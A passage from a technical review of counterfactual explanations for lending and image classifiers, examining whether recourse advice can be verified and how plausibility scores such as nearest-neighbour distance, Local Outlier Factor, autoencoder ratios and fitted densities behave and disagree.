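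If the same student had gone to office hours, with the same stress and the same sleep, the score would have been 1, a certain pass. That is the true counterfactual. At a resit two weeks later, ability is the same, but stress and sleep take new values. If these come from the same distributions as before, the expected score after office hours is 3, with a variance of 2, and the chance of passing is about 0.92. (Plečko and colleagues print 0.76, but their calculation drops the factor of 2 on ability.)

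The university knows none of the hidden traits, only that the student skipped office hours and scored 0. That is the average score for students who skipped, so it doesn't suggest high or low ability. The student's expected score at the resit is then 1, the pass mark, and the chance of passing is 0.5. So the same advice to the same student has a success rate of 1, 0.92 or 0.5, depending on what we hold fixed and what we know.

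Passing the resit doesn't prove that office hours would have made the difference the first time, because the student might have slept better before the resit. A student who ignored the advice could pass for the same reason. Failing it doesn't prove that office hours wouldn't have helped, since the resit may have fallen in a bad fortnight. If stress is typically one standard deviation higher at resits and sleep is one lower, the 0.92 falls to 0.5, and the 0.5 to about 0.14.

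A second attempt comes close to the counterfactual only when nearly everything hidden about the person is stable. But an applicant who wants a loan next year is asking about a future outcome, which will be observable. *Individual Causal Inference with Structural Causal Model* (2025) reserves the word "counterfactual" for what can no longer happen and calls options that are still open "alternatives". For recourse, then, the relevant outcome is observable in principle, but it is unavailable when the bank writes its letter and later exists only for people who acted on the advice. This is why records of the same people before and after a change are valuable.

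### Judgements as a standard

Plausibility to people seems to be the exception, because it is defined by what judges believe, and we can ask them. If six out of ten loan officers find case B believable, then B is believable to most of those officers, and no further fact could show otherwise. The result holds for those judges and the question they answered.

Asking loan officers to rate plausibility doesn't settle the other two senses. The officers may disagree about how often people apply for a loan just after changing jobs. Records could show who is right, and the majority could be wrong. Or they may agree about the frequency but disagree about how unusual a case can be and still be believable, which records can't settle. A single average rating doesn't show which of these disagreements the officers have.

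With some generators, the user specifies which features may change and by how much. Asemota and Hooker accept that this works when the user knows the data and the people well, but warn that there may be too many features to make a principled decision, and that social bias can easily enter the user's choices.

The applicant is the best source on whether a change is achievable, but not a perfect one. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that people may be unable to state all the constraints on their lives. A lender could try to fill the gaps by collecting data on the applicant's health, family and plans, but Barocas and colleagues call that a privacy disaster and see a paradox in invading someone's privacy for the sake of their autonomy.

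### Whether averages are enough

A regulator might reply that nobody needs the truth about each individual. Experiments can measure averages, and a good standard could be that a bank's advice works for 90% of the people who receive it.

Averages answer some questions. Setting X to 1 for everybody leads to approval for half the population in both models above. But the bank advises only people it has refused. Among refused people with X = 0, the switch would have led to approval for 41% in the first model and 59% in the second, because it helps those who narrowly missed in the first and those who did worst in the second. So this average depends on the part of the model that no trial can reveal.

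Averages can also hide people for whom the method fails. *Synthetic Counterfactual Labels for Efficient Conformal Counterfactual Inference* (2025) constructs ranges that contain the true counterfactual outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%, but this probability is an average over the population. A method that is right 95% of the time for 90% of people and 45% of the time for the other 10% still meets a 90% guarantee.

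A model can predict observed outcomes accurately and still be wrong about counterfactual ones. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) covers simulators that predict how a person would fare under each of two conditions, and proposes testing them on the condition the person actually experienced. If a simulator fails this test, there is little reason to trust its prediction for the other condition. Treating a pass as evidence about that other condition requires an assumption, as the paper acknowledges, and both of the models above would pass.

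Karimi and colleagues nevertheless make a good case for averaging over similar people. They hold the features that an action doesn't affect at the applicant's own values and average over everyone who shares those values. They recommend this when the hidden factors may change between applications, and individual predictions when the factors are stable. By that test, an average is often the right target for advice about next year, although it can't show what would have happened to the applicant herself.

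### What causal assumptions add, and what they cost

A causal graph has an arrow from each feature to those it directly influences. Plečko and colleagues show why such a graph is useful with the example of a lender that approves people whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1. The lender refuses an applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. If her spending stays the same when her income rises, she needs 0.5 more income to be approved. If she spends half of any increase, she needs 1 more, and if she spends all of it, no increase will help.

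To predict one person's outcome, the lender also needs an equation for each arrow. It then infers the applicant's hidden traits from her record, changes the feature she would act on, and recalculates everything downstream. With additive noise, where the hidden trait is added to the effect of the other features, the lender infers the trait by subtraction.

In the example of the two models, assuming additive noise rules out 1 − U, so the first model must be right and the person would have scored 1.5. Assuming that everyone keeps their rank gives the same score, because someone who scored better than 69% of people under X = 0 would also have done so under X = 1. Both assumptions are often reasonable, but neither comes from the data, which would look the same if the second model were true.

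Karimi and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong assumption in simulations whose equations they knew. The table gives the percentage of people for whom the recommended action would have led to approval under those equations. The Gaussian process assumes additive noise but averages over many possible equations. The group average is the method based on similar people. The loan simulation has seven features, and its figures are for a linear classifier.

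| Method | Three features, linear world | Three features, non-linear world | Loan simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equations | 100 | 54 | 19 |
| One flexible fit | 90 | 91 | 41 |
| Gaussian process | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Group average | 89 | 98 | 94 |

With two other classifiers on the loan simulation, the linear equations did much better, at 80% and 94%, so the damage depends on the classifier. Allowing for uncertainty about the equations clearly helps, but it makes the advice more demanding. In the loan simulation, the group average required changes about 50% larger than necessary. All four methods also received the correct causal graph, which a real lender would have to supply.

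The survey by Karimi and colleagues reports that neither the causal graph nor its equations can be identified from observational data alone. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), which proposed treating recourse as intervention in a causal model, gives its reliance on the true graph and equations as its main limitation. Experiments can at least test a graph. According to *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), a missing arrow between two features implies that changing one in a randomised trial makes no difference to the other. The further assumptions about individuals cannot be tested this way, and for a feature like race the trial is impossible. Asemota and Hooker consider causal graphs powerful in theory but largely intractable with dozens or hundreds of features.

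*Symmetries of Counterfactuals* (Braun, Daoud and Peña, 2026) shows that additional information about people can rule out some of the competing models. Suppose the students in the morning and evening classes had said beforehand when they usually get up. If early risers did better than the others in the morning and worse in the evening, we could see the reversal. The more the hidden trait differs between such groups, the fewer models remain, and with enough variation only one is left.

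They tried this on a trial that randomly assigned HIV patients to one drug (532 people) or two (522 people). The outcome was a pair of immune-cell counts after 20 weeks, and the additional information was the same two counts before treatment. Three standard ways of matching outcomes under one treatment to outcomes under the other passed the test. A version with one hidden dimension reversed, much like the second model above, failed with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. But the test couldn't distinguish between the three that passed, and versions that differed by a rotation of up to 10 degrees also passed.

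The method assumes that earlier counts affect later ones only through the patient's hidden state. Braun and colleagues find this plausible for immune status but say that passing the test doesn't verify it. The assumption would be harder to defend in lending, where past income, for instance, may affect present savings directly as well as reflecting some hidden trait.

### Explanations that recommend nothing

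Wachter and colleagues would consider much of this beside the point. They say a counterfactual explanation describes only what the model has learned, which need not be true, as with the model that favours tall applicants. They deliberately left out causal models, arguing that these are hard to build and to explain to lay people, and may be irrelevant. They add that treating the features as independent suits someone checking her file for errors.

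A counterfactual explanation is a claim about the predictive model. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) uses this to distinguish such explanations from causal inference, which rests on assumptions about the world that the observed data can't test directly. The assumptions behind counterfactual explanations concern the model instead. Whether the model would approve case A doesn't depend on how anyone gets a raise. A bank that claims only this needs no causal ground truth, but it then can't advertise its explanations as plausible changes. A generator that discards valid counterfactuals because they are unrealistic already relies on assumptions about the world.

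Barocas and colleagues argue that explanations are useful to the people who receive them only under assumptions that are easy to overlook, such as that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action and that everything else stays the same while the person acts. They discuss a lender that considers income and length of employment and tells a refused applicant to earn more. If he finds a better-paid job, his length of employment drops to zero and he may be refused again. If he waits for a raise, his length of employment grows too, and a smaller raise than he was told he needed may be enough. An explanation that mentions only income is misleading in both cases, although it describes the model correctly.

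The scaling constants decided between cases C and D, but they can't serve as ground truth. They come from the lender's data and don't measure how hard it is for the applicant to earn more or to wait.

Barocas and colleagues also note that lenders routinely retrain their models, so advice can become outdated before anyone has followed it. They report a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise the lender must keep even if the model has changed. This would protect our applicant if she reached the exact record in the letter, but not if she got the higher income by taking a new job and lost the two years she had built up in her old one.

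## Scores based on density and distance

Because plausibility has no ground truth, researchers usually compute a score instead. The score compares the counterfactual with real records, such as those of the bank's past applicants, and serves as a proxy for plausibility as data. The formulas define "ordinary" differently, and each gives good scores to some implausible records.

### Distance to real records

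The simplest score is the distance from the counterfactual to the real records that resemble it most. Dandl and colleagues write it as

Σᵢ wᵢ · d(x′, xᵢ)

where x₁ to xₖ are the k records nearest to the counterfactual x′ and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, uses the version with equal weights, which is a plain average. A lower score means a more plausible counterfactual.

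For d, Dandl and colleagues use the Gower distance, which handles both numerical and categorical features. It divides the difference in each numerical feature by that feature's range in the data, counts a categorical feature as 0 if it matches and 1 if it doesn't, and averages over all features. Suppose the bank's applicants span 50 years in age, 100,000 in income and 40 years in job tenure. Case C is 33 years old, with an income of 33,000 and 3 years in the job. If the nearest real applicant is 34, earns 34,000 and also has 3 years in the job, the distance is (0.02 + 0.01 + 0) / 3 = 0.01.

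With k = 1, a single stray record can make an impossible counterfactual look good. Suppose a clerk typed 15 years in the job instead of 1.5 for a 19-year-old who earns 24,000. A counterfactual aged 20 with the same income and 15 years in the job is then only 0.007 from a real record, closer than case C. With k = 5, the score averages the distances to five neighbours. If everyone else was at least 16 when they started their job, the other four neighbours are each at least 0.073 away, and the average is at least 0.06. Dandl and colleagues point out the same weakness in MOC, the earlier generator they build on, which uses k = 1 by default. Its search also rewards proximity, so it can end up next to an isolated record.

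A large k can worsen the score of a counterfactual that closely resembles real applicants from a small group. If the data contain only six such applicants and k is 20, the other fourteen neighbours come from other groups and are farther away. Outliers also affect the Gower distance, because it divides each numeric difference by the feature's range. If incomes run from 10,000 to 110,000, a difference of 6,000 contributes 0.06 before averaging. Adding one applicant with an income of 400,000 increases the range to 390,000, and the same difference contributes about 0.015.

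Other scores use only records from the target class. The implausibility measure of Altmeyer and colleagues averages the distance over a set S of real target-class cases:

(1/|S|) · Σ d(x′, z), over all z in S

This average can give a good score to a point with no applicants near it. Suppose half of the approved applicants earn about 30,000 and the other half about 90,000, with nobody in between. The average distance is 30,000 from any income between the two groups, so 60,000 scores as well as 30,000. With squared distances, 60,000 scores best of all. *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem by averaging over only the closest 10% of the target class, since 60,000 is still about 30,000 away from those applicants, while 30,000 is close to them. But 10% of 5,000 approved applicants is 500 people, so for a point in a group of 50, the average is again mostly over people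 outside the group.

### Local Outlier Factor

The Local Outlier Factor (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000 for finding outliers, compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. It takes four steps:

1. For each real record z, find the distance to its k-th nearest record. This is the k-distance of z.
2. Define the reachability distance from x′ to z as the actual distance or the k-distance of z, whichever is larger. This limits the effect of records that happen to lie very close together.
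3. Average the reachability distances from x′ to its k nearest records, and divide 1 by the result. This is the local reachability density, lrd(x′).
4. Divide the average density of the neighbours by the density of x′:

LOF(x′) = (1/k) · Σ lrd(z) / lrd(x′), over the k nearest records z

A value near 1 means that the data are about as dense around x′ as around its neighbours, and a value well above 1 means that x′ is more isolated than they are.

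Because LOF is a ratio, it doesn't measure how sparse a whole region is. Suppose income is the only feature, k = 2, and there is one applicant at every 1,000 up to 60,000 and one at every 10,000 from 200,000 to 400,000. A counterfactual at 65,000 has an average reachability distance of 5,500, against 1,500 for each of its neighbours, so its LOF is 3.7. A counterfactual at 305,000 has an average of 10,000, the same as its neighbours, so its LOF is exactly 1. Both are 5,000 from the nearest real applicant, but the second scores better even though applicants in its region are a tenth as dense.

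Identical records can also distort LOF. If more than k applicants have the same record, the distances among them are zero and their density is infinite. The Python library scikit-learn, which many researchers use to compute LOF, adds 10⁻¹⁰ to the average distance to avoid dividing by zero, so the density becomes 10¹⁰. A counterfactual at a distance of 0.01 from these copies then has a LOF of about 100 million.

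This may explain an odd result in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues, 2024), which introduced PPCEF, the generator that builds a density estimate into its search. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit lines, all of PPCEF's counterfactuals for a logistic regression model passed a density test, but their average LOF was 64.7 million. The average would be the same if 1% of them had a LOF of 6.47 billion and the rest were near 1, so we can infer almost nothing from it about the typical counterfactual.

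### Reconstruction by an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then rebuilds the record from them. After training on real records, it tends to rebuild familiar combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly. *Fair Recourse for All* therefore measures plausibility by the squared reconstruction error,

‖x′ − AE(x′)‖²

where AE(x′) is the rebuilt record and a lower error is better. It uses a denoising autoencoder, which learns by recovering clean records from noisy versions.

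Reconstruction error measures how far a record departs from the pattern the autoencoder has learned, but some absurd records fit that pattern perfectly. If job tenure in a dataset always equals age minus 22, a linear autoencoder that compresses each record to a single number can store the age and calculate the tenure from it. It will then reconstruct the record of a 150-year-old with 128 years in the job without any error.

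Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, proposed two ratios that compare several autoencoders:

IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_target(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − AE_original(x′)‖² + ε)

IM2 = ‖AE_target(x′) − AE_all(x′)‖² / (‖x′‖₁ + ε)

Each subscript shows whether the autoencoder was trained on the target class, the class of the original input, or all classes. ‖x′‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in x′, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Lower values are better for both scores. An IM1 below 1 means that the target-class autoencoder rebuilds the counterfactual better than the original-class one. A low IM2 means that the target-class autoencoder and the general one produce similar results.

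IM1 is a ratio, so it doesn't reflect how large the two errors are. Errors of 10 and 20 give 0.5, while errors of 0.02 and 0.03 give 0.67, so a record that neither network can rebuild may score better than one that both rebuild almost perfectly. IM2 compares the two rebuilt images with each other, not with the counterfactual. If both networks turn a garbled digit into the same clean 5, the digit's IM2 is zero, the best possible score. In tables of standardised features, 0 stands for the average, so a very ordinary person has values close to 0 throughout. This makes IM2's denominator small and the score worse.

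### Fitted densities

A more direct approach is to fit a model of the density p(x) and use its value at the counterfactual as the score. PPCEF does this with a normalising flow. The flow starts from a variable z with a simple known distribution, usually a normal one, and passes it through a chain of reversible functions f₁ to f_K until the output is distributed like the data. To score a record, the flow runs backwards to find the z that corresponds to it, and then computes

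log p(x) = log p(z) − Σₖ log |det(∂fₖ/∂zₖ₋₁)|

The second term corrects for stretching, because density falls wherever a function spreads the points out. Training adjusts the functions to maximize log p for the real records. In PPCEF the flow also takes the class as an input, so it can estimate the density within the target class.

The correction term causes the dependence on scale that Le Lan and Dinh pointed out. For example, income measured as a multiple of the median might follow a lognormal(0,1) distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A flow can represent this with the single function x = eᶻ. The function's slope is x, so the density of an income is the normal density of its logarithm divided by the income.

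| Income (multiple of the median) | Density in raw units | Density in log units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.368 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An income of about a third of the median is more plausible than the median when density is measured in raw units, but less plausible when it is measured in log units. Changing from euros to thousands of euros doesn't affect the order, because it multiplies every density by the same factor. The order can change only when the new scale stretches some parts of the range more than others, as a logarithm does.

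With many features, the point of highest density is unlike almost any real case. For example, if records have 100 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the densest record is exactly average in all 100. Its density is about 5 × 10²¹ times that of a typical record, which lies about 10 units away. Nearly all records lie between 8 and 12 units away, because the volume at that distance is large enough to outweigh the low density. A generator that only increases density will therefore move towards the all-average record, which almost no real person resembles.

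Fitted models can also give high densities to inputs unlike their training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained flows and other density models on photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on.

PPCEF avoids the pull towards the centre by using a threshold δ, which Wielopolski and colleagues set at the median density of the training data. The penalty is max(δ − p(x′ | y⁺), 0), so the search gains nothing from raising the density beyond δ. They also report the share of counterfactuals that reach the threshold. About half of the real training records fall below the median, so a set of realistic counterfactuals should reach it about half the time. CBCE, a method that combines feature values from pairs of real cases,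 reached it 54% of the time on HELOC and 49% on a law-school dataset. Its rate on the other datasets ranged from 10% to 79% and was lower on most of them. PPCEF's rate with logistic regression was 99% or 100% on all seven datasets, which means its counterfactuals are more typical than the real records.

Dandl and colleagues estimate density with an adversarial random forest, which suits tables that mix numbers and categories. They first create artificial records and train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to tell them from real ones. Each tree sorts the records into small groups called leaves. They then create more realistic records by drawing each feature separately from the real values within a leaf, and train a new forest on those. They repeat this until the forest can no longer tell real from artificial. The density estimate is

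p̂(x) = Σₗ πₗ · Πⱼ p̂ₗⱼ(xⱼ)

The sum runs over the leaves that contain x. The weight πₗ is the share of real records in leaf l, averaged over the trees, and p̂ₗⱼ is the distribution of feature j inside that leaf. Multiplying the features' densities is correct only if the features are independent within each leaf. If a leaf holds both 19-year-olds in their first job and 40-year-olds with 15 years of service, the product gives a positive density to a 19-year-old with 15 years of service.

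MOC requires every objective to lie between 0 and 1, with lower values being better, so Dandl and colleagues convert this estimate to e^(−p̂(x)). This keeps the order of the records, which MOC mainly uses to rank them. But densities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, which differ by a factor of 1,000, become 0.999999 and 0.999999999, so an average of the converted scores can hide large differences in density.

### Small groups

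Asemota and Hooker warn that density can disadvantage ethnic minorities. When ethnicity is one of the features, this follows from arithmetic, because a record's density is its group's share of the population multiplied by the density of the other features within that group. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of approved applicants and the majority 95%, and the other features have the same distribution in both groups. Every minority record then has one nineteenth the density of an otherwise identical majority record.

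A median threshold can exclude the minority completely. With three other features that are independent and normally distributed, half of all approved applicants have a density above about 29% of the maximum, but the most typical member of the minority reaches only 5%. No counterfactual for a minority applicant can then pass if ethnicity has to stay fixed, however typical it is within her group. If the bank has refused the minority more often in the past, they make up an even smaller share of the approved applicants, which lowers their densities further.

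One remedy is to estimate the density separately within each group, which removes the factor of nineteen but requires the lender to know each applicant's ethnicity and have enough records from each group. LOF also removes the factor if the nearest neighbours all belong to the same group, because the group's share appears in both of the densities it compares and cancels. LOF's insensitivity to sparse regions, which gave the counterfactual at 305,000 a perfect score, is an advantage here. Whether it is better in general depends on whether rarity alone should count against a record, and for minorities there is a good case that it should not.

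### Agreement of a second classifier

Another kind of score asks whether a second model, g, trained separately from the one being explained, also assigns the counterfactuals to the target class:

(1/n) · Σᵢ 1[g(x′ᵢ) = y⁺]

The term in brackets is 1 when the models agree and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of the n counterfactuals on which they agree. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* proposed this for images as the Oracle score, because a tiny adversarial change that alters one network's prediction may not alter another's.

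Agreement is evidence that an approval doesn't depend on the quirks of one model, but two models can agree about a record that could never exist. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, require much more agreement, and their formula shows why even this isn't enough. They look for counterfactuals that would be valid for every model in a set of almost equally accurate ones. For linear models, the lowest score that any model in their approximate set gives x′ is

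θ̂ᵀx′ − √(2ε · x′ᵀH⁻¹x′)

where θ̂ contains the weights of the best-fitting model, ε is the extra training loss allowed, and H describes how sharply the loss rises as the weights change. Multiplying every feature of x′ by 10 multiplies both terms by 10. If approval requires a score above zero, a counterfactual that all the models approve remains approved when it moves ten times as far from the average applicant. Turbal and colleagues call this agreement robustness and use LOF to measure plausibility separately.

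### Scores that ignore the starting point

None of these formulas contains the applicant's original record. IM1 uses her original class, but not her features.

This is why case D, the applicant at 29 instead of 33, does well on all of these scores. The bank has many records like D, so D is close to several real ones, lies in a region as dense as theirs, and is easy for an autoencoder to reconstruct. If applicants like D usually get loans, a second classifier is likely to approve D too. D is impossible only because the applicant is already 33, which the scores don't take into account.

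Turbal and colleagues found a real case of this kind in a German credit dataset, where one of their robust counterfactuals changed the applicant's age. They held fixed the features that nobody can change and added a penalty for each altered feature. The new counterfactual reduced the loan's size and length instead. Guerrero and Rojas (2025), in *ACE*, likewise hold age and gender fixed, separately from their LOF test. Such rules exclude D, but someone has to write them for each dataset.

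### One name for different measurements

Papers from 2025 and 2026 use the word "plausibility" for scores with different scales and even opposite directions.

| Source | Measure of plausibility | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Guerrero and Rojas | LOF rescaled to between 0 and 1 | higher |
| Bilkhoo and colleagues | average of LOF labels, each +1 or −1 | higher |
| Turbal and colleagues | LOF itself | close to 1 |
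| *Fair Recourse for All* | squared reconstruction error | lower |
| Kinjo | average distance to the nearest training records | lower |

The first three scores all start from the local outlier factor (LOF). Guerrero and Rojas reject candidates with a LOF above 1.5, which is a value below −1.5 in scikit-learn because it reports LOF with a minus sign so that higher is better. For their comparisons, they use an "affinity" of e^(1 − LOF), capped at 1. Bilkhoo and colleagues compare each counterfactual with 20 neighbours from the target class, label it +1 if it counts as normal and −1 if it counts as an outlier, and average the labels. Their own method scores 0.72 on California Housing, which means that 86% of its counterfactuals counted as normal.

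These choices can reverse a ranking. Suppose one generator produces 100 counterfactuals with a LOF of 1.4, and another produces 50 with a LOF of 1.0 and 50 with 1.6. The results below use scikit-learn's default cut-off of 1.5 for the labels.

| | All at 1.4 | Half at 1.0, half at 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average LOF | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| Average affinity | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Average label | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The second generator scores better on LOF and affinity, but the first has a perfect score on labels. Preferring either one could be reasonable, depending on whether a few clear outliers matter more than a general drift away from the data.

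The names of scores can be misleading even within one paper, because "plausibility" and "implausibility" may not be opposites. Bilkhoo and colleagues compute plausibility from the LOF labels and implausibility as the distance to the closest tenth of the target class. On California Housing with a neural network, ECCCo had a plausibility of −0.61 and the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues had 0.47, but both had an implausibility of 0.20.

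Some comparisons also favour the method that a paper introduces. Guerrero and Rojas use LOF to remove outliers during their search and then compare generators on affinity, which is LOF in another form. In one set of tests on the German credit data, their method averaged 0.94 and BayCon, a competitor, averaged 0.23. Bilkhoo and colleagues' main results use the setting that gave their method the best plausibility. A lead on a quantity that a generator was built or tuned to improve is weak evidence that its counterfactuals are more realistic in general, although neither practice makes the scores false.

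### What the scores are good for

Despite these problems, automatic scores have practical advantages. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note that these scores need no experiments with people, which can save time and money. They also note that people's ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and with their cultural background, that developers who judge their own systems are prone to confirmation bias, and that a few hand-picked examples prove little. With a formula, everyone who uses the same data and settings at least gets the same score.

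The scores, unlike human ratings, are also fast enough to use inside a search, where a generator may need to test thousands of candidates. PPCEF took about 12 seconds to produce counterfactuals for the whole HELOC test set with a logistic regression model.

Scores based on density and distance work best on gross errors, such as the student's counterfactual with a grade-point average of 8.4. If the real averages in the data run from 1.5 to 4, this value is 4.4 points from the nearest one, which is 1.76 times the whole range. Two real students can differ by at most the range itself. Even the distance to the single nearest record is enough to detect this error without a human judge.

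A bad score doesn't prove that a counterfactual is unrealistic. The applicant who sold the film rights to her novel would score badly on most of these measures, and a typical member of a small minority would score badly on some of them. A lender that automatically discards every counterfactual with a bad score will lose such cases, so it would do better to have someone review those counterfactuals first.

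## Tests of the scores against known distributions and against each other

To test a plausibility score, researchers need counterfactuals whose plausibility they already know. One way to get them is to generate artificial records from a known distribution, so that researchers can calculate how common any record is. They can't do this calculation for real applicants or photographs, so they usually check whether different scores agree.

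### Invented populations

Dandl and colleagues compared two scores, the density estimate from their adversarial random forest and the distance to the nearest real records, on six populations they invented. Three have only two features. The other three are random Bayesian networks with 5, 10 and 20 variables, in which each variable's distribution depends on the variables with arrows pointing to it. Multiplying the conditional probabilities of all the values in a record gives its true likelihood.

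One of the two-feature populations has two classes of equal size. The first feature, x₁, varies widely. The second follows a narrow normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, centred on sin(x₁) + 1 in one class and sin(x₁) − 1 in the other, so the data form two wavy bands. By the formula, the record (0, 1), in the middle of a band, is about 130 times as likely as (0, 0), halfway between the bands.

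For each population, Dandl and colleagues trained a classifier on 5,000 records and chose ten new records to explain. Five generators then proposed candidates, usually 1,000 per record. The researchers kept the valid ones that no other candidate beat on closeness, sparsity and the generator's own plausibility score taken together. Within each resulting set, they computed the rank correlation between each score and the true likelihood. The correlation is 1 if both put the counterfactuals in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

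The median correlation was 0.84 for the forest density and 0.69 for the nearest-neighbour distance. If the quantities are related as jointly normal variables are, the forest density orders a random pair of counterfactuals correctly about 82% of the time and the distance about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. The p-value for the difference was about 7 in a million, but the test treats every set as independent, although the sets came from only six populations.

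This is good evidence that a density estimate can measure plausibility as data, but the test was easier than lending would be. Dandl and colleagues kept only the random networks on which a classifier was more than 95% accurate, and borrowers who repay are much harder to tell apart from borrowers who default. The medians also pool all six populations, so they don't show how much accuracy falls between 2 and 20 features. As with any density, a different scale for the features could change the correct order.

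The choice of counterfactuals may also have affected the correlations. Two of the five generators had searched for small nearest-neighbour distances and two had used the forest. Such a search tends to find records whose plausibility its own score overestimates, so the score looks less accurate on that generator's results. Because two generators used each score, the effect may roughly cancel out.

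No result of this kind can show that a counterfactual is plausible as a change. Dandl and colleagues acknowledge this, and their coffee example illustrates it. A model rated a Taiwanese coffee, grown at 800 metres, as bad. One counterfactual moves the farm to Colombia, at 1,736 metres, replaces the Typica variety with Caturra, and changes the harvest year from 2014 to 2013. This is realistic as data, because Caturra was the variety most often grown in Colombia. But the grower can't move a farm to another continent or change the year of a past harvest.

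### Images with known differences

Nobody can calculate the true likelihood of a photograph, so some researchers use images for which they know what distinguishes one class from another.

*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* uses FakeMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with random labels. Only the position of a dot in the top-left corner encodes the label, so a good counterfactual moves the dot and leaves the digit unchanged. The paper tests the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues, the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise, and a generator based on an invertible network, which can classify and create images. A separate classifier for the original digits shows whether the digit has changed.

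Only the invertible network left the digits unchanged, and all the realism scores ranked it first, but they did not all rank the same method second. On the two autoencoder ratios, where lower is better, the prototype method came second on IM1 (1.03 against 1.22 for the 2017 method), and the 2017 method came second on IM2 (0.49 against 1.23 for the prototype method, after multiplying by 100). The invertible network's lead may be partly due to its architecture, because it was explaining its own decisions while the other two generators explained a conventional network.

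In *SCOUT*, Wang and Vasconcelos (2020) use annotations on real photographs as a substitute for ground truth. Each explanation highlights a region in the original photograph and a matching region in a real photograph of another class, such as the throats and bills of two species of albatross. One dataset covers 200 kinds of bird, with 15 marked parts and attributes such as colour. Wang and Vasconcelos measure how much each part differs between each pair of species, and count the 80% of combinations of part and species pair with the largest differences as correct. In the other dataset, of scenes, an object counts as correct if it occurs in one type of scene and never in the other.

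With one of the two networks tested, SCOUT's regions had a precision of 0.84 when the second species was chosen at random, compared with 0.76 for an earlier method by Goyal and colleagues. When the second species was the one a weaker network had predicted, usually a similar bird, precision fell to 0.64 for SCOUT and 0.56 for the earlier method. The scores for randomly chosen species are less impressive than they look, because a bird part picked at random would count as correct about 80% of the time.

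These annotations test whether an explanation points to a real difference between species. They do not test plausibility as data, which is guaranteed because both photographs are real. They can also penalise a faithful explanation. If a network recognises an albatross by the sea behind it, an explanation that correctly highlights the sea loses precision.

*Explaining Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Velazquez, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) objects to testing on datasets such as CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, because the labels don't fully describe the images and some, such as "Attractive", are subjective. The objection applies to *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, which uses the "Attractive" label to check what else changes when a generator adds or removes make-up. Velazquez and colleagues built synthetic images whose attributes describe them completely. If the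 designer of such a dataset also decided how often each combination of attributes occurs, the true likelihood would be known, and the test that Dandl and colleagues ran on tabular data would work for images too.

### Do the scores agree on real images?

Two scores that both correlate strongly with the truth must correlate with each other. If each has a rank correlation of 0.84 with the truth, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.41, and it will be about 0.71 if their errors are unrelated.

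Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Does Target Class Matter?*, measured this agreement on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They ran five generators on nine neural networks and tried to turn each of 100 images into every other class. One generator, alibi-CF, roughly follows the 2017 method, and another, alibi-Proto-CF, implements the prototype method. The other three, Min-Edit, C-Min-Edit and PIECE, search among the images that a separate generative network can produce.

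They also proposed a new score, Moran's I, which comes from geography and measures whether neighbouring places have similar values. For an image with n pixels, it is

I = (n / W) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i and x̄ is the average brightness. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if pixels i and j touch, including at a corner, and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of the weights. Each pair of touching pixels adds to the score if both are brighter than average or both are darker, and subtracts from it if they differ. A 28 × 28 image that is black on the left and white on the right scores 0.94. Random noise scores about 0.

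Kareem and colleagues describe −1 as the score of a perfectly alternating pattern, but with their weights a 28 × 28 checkerboard scores −0.02, about the same as noise. This is because each square differs from its neighbours at the sides and matches those at the corners. The discrepancy hardly matters for their purpose, since a checkerboard and noise both score far below a normal digit. In their example, a 7 scores 0.72, and the alibi-Proto-CF counterfactual, which has a checkerboard pattern in one corner, scores 0.45.

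Moran's I can detect speckle and similar artefacts, but it doesn't depend on what the image shows. A smooth blob that resembles no digit can score as well as a perfect 3. An adversarial image with invisible changes scores almost the same as the original. This probably explains why alibi-CF, which changed the digits by far the least, averaged 0.68, close to the best score of 0.70.

The table gives the averages for the digits. Arrows show whether higher or lower is better.

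| Generator | IM1 ↓ | IM2 ↓ | "Implausibility" ↑ | Moran's I ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 3.31 | 0.109 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Min-Edit | 3.46 | 0.108 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| PIECE | 3.03 | 0.088 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| alibi-CF | 1.60 | 0.111 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| alibi-Proto-CF | 1.08 | 0.253 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

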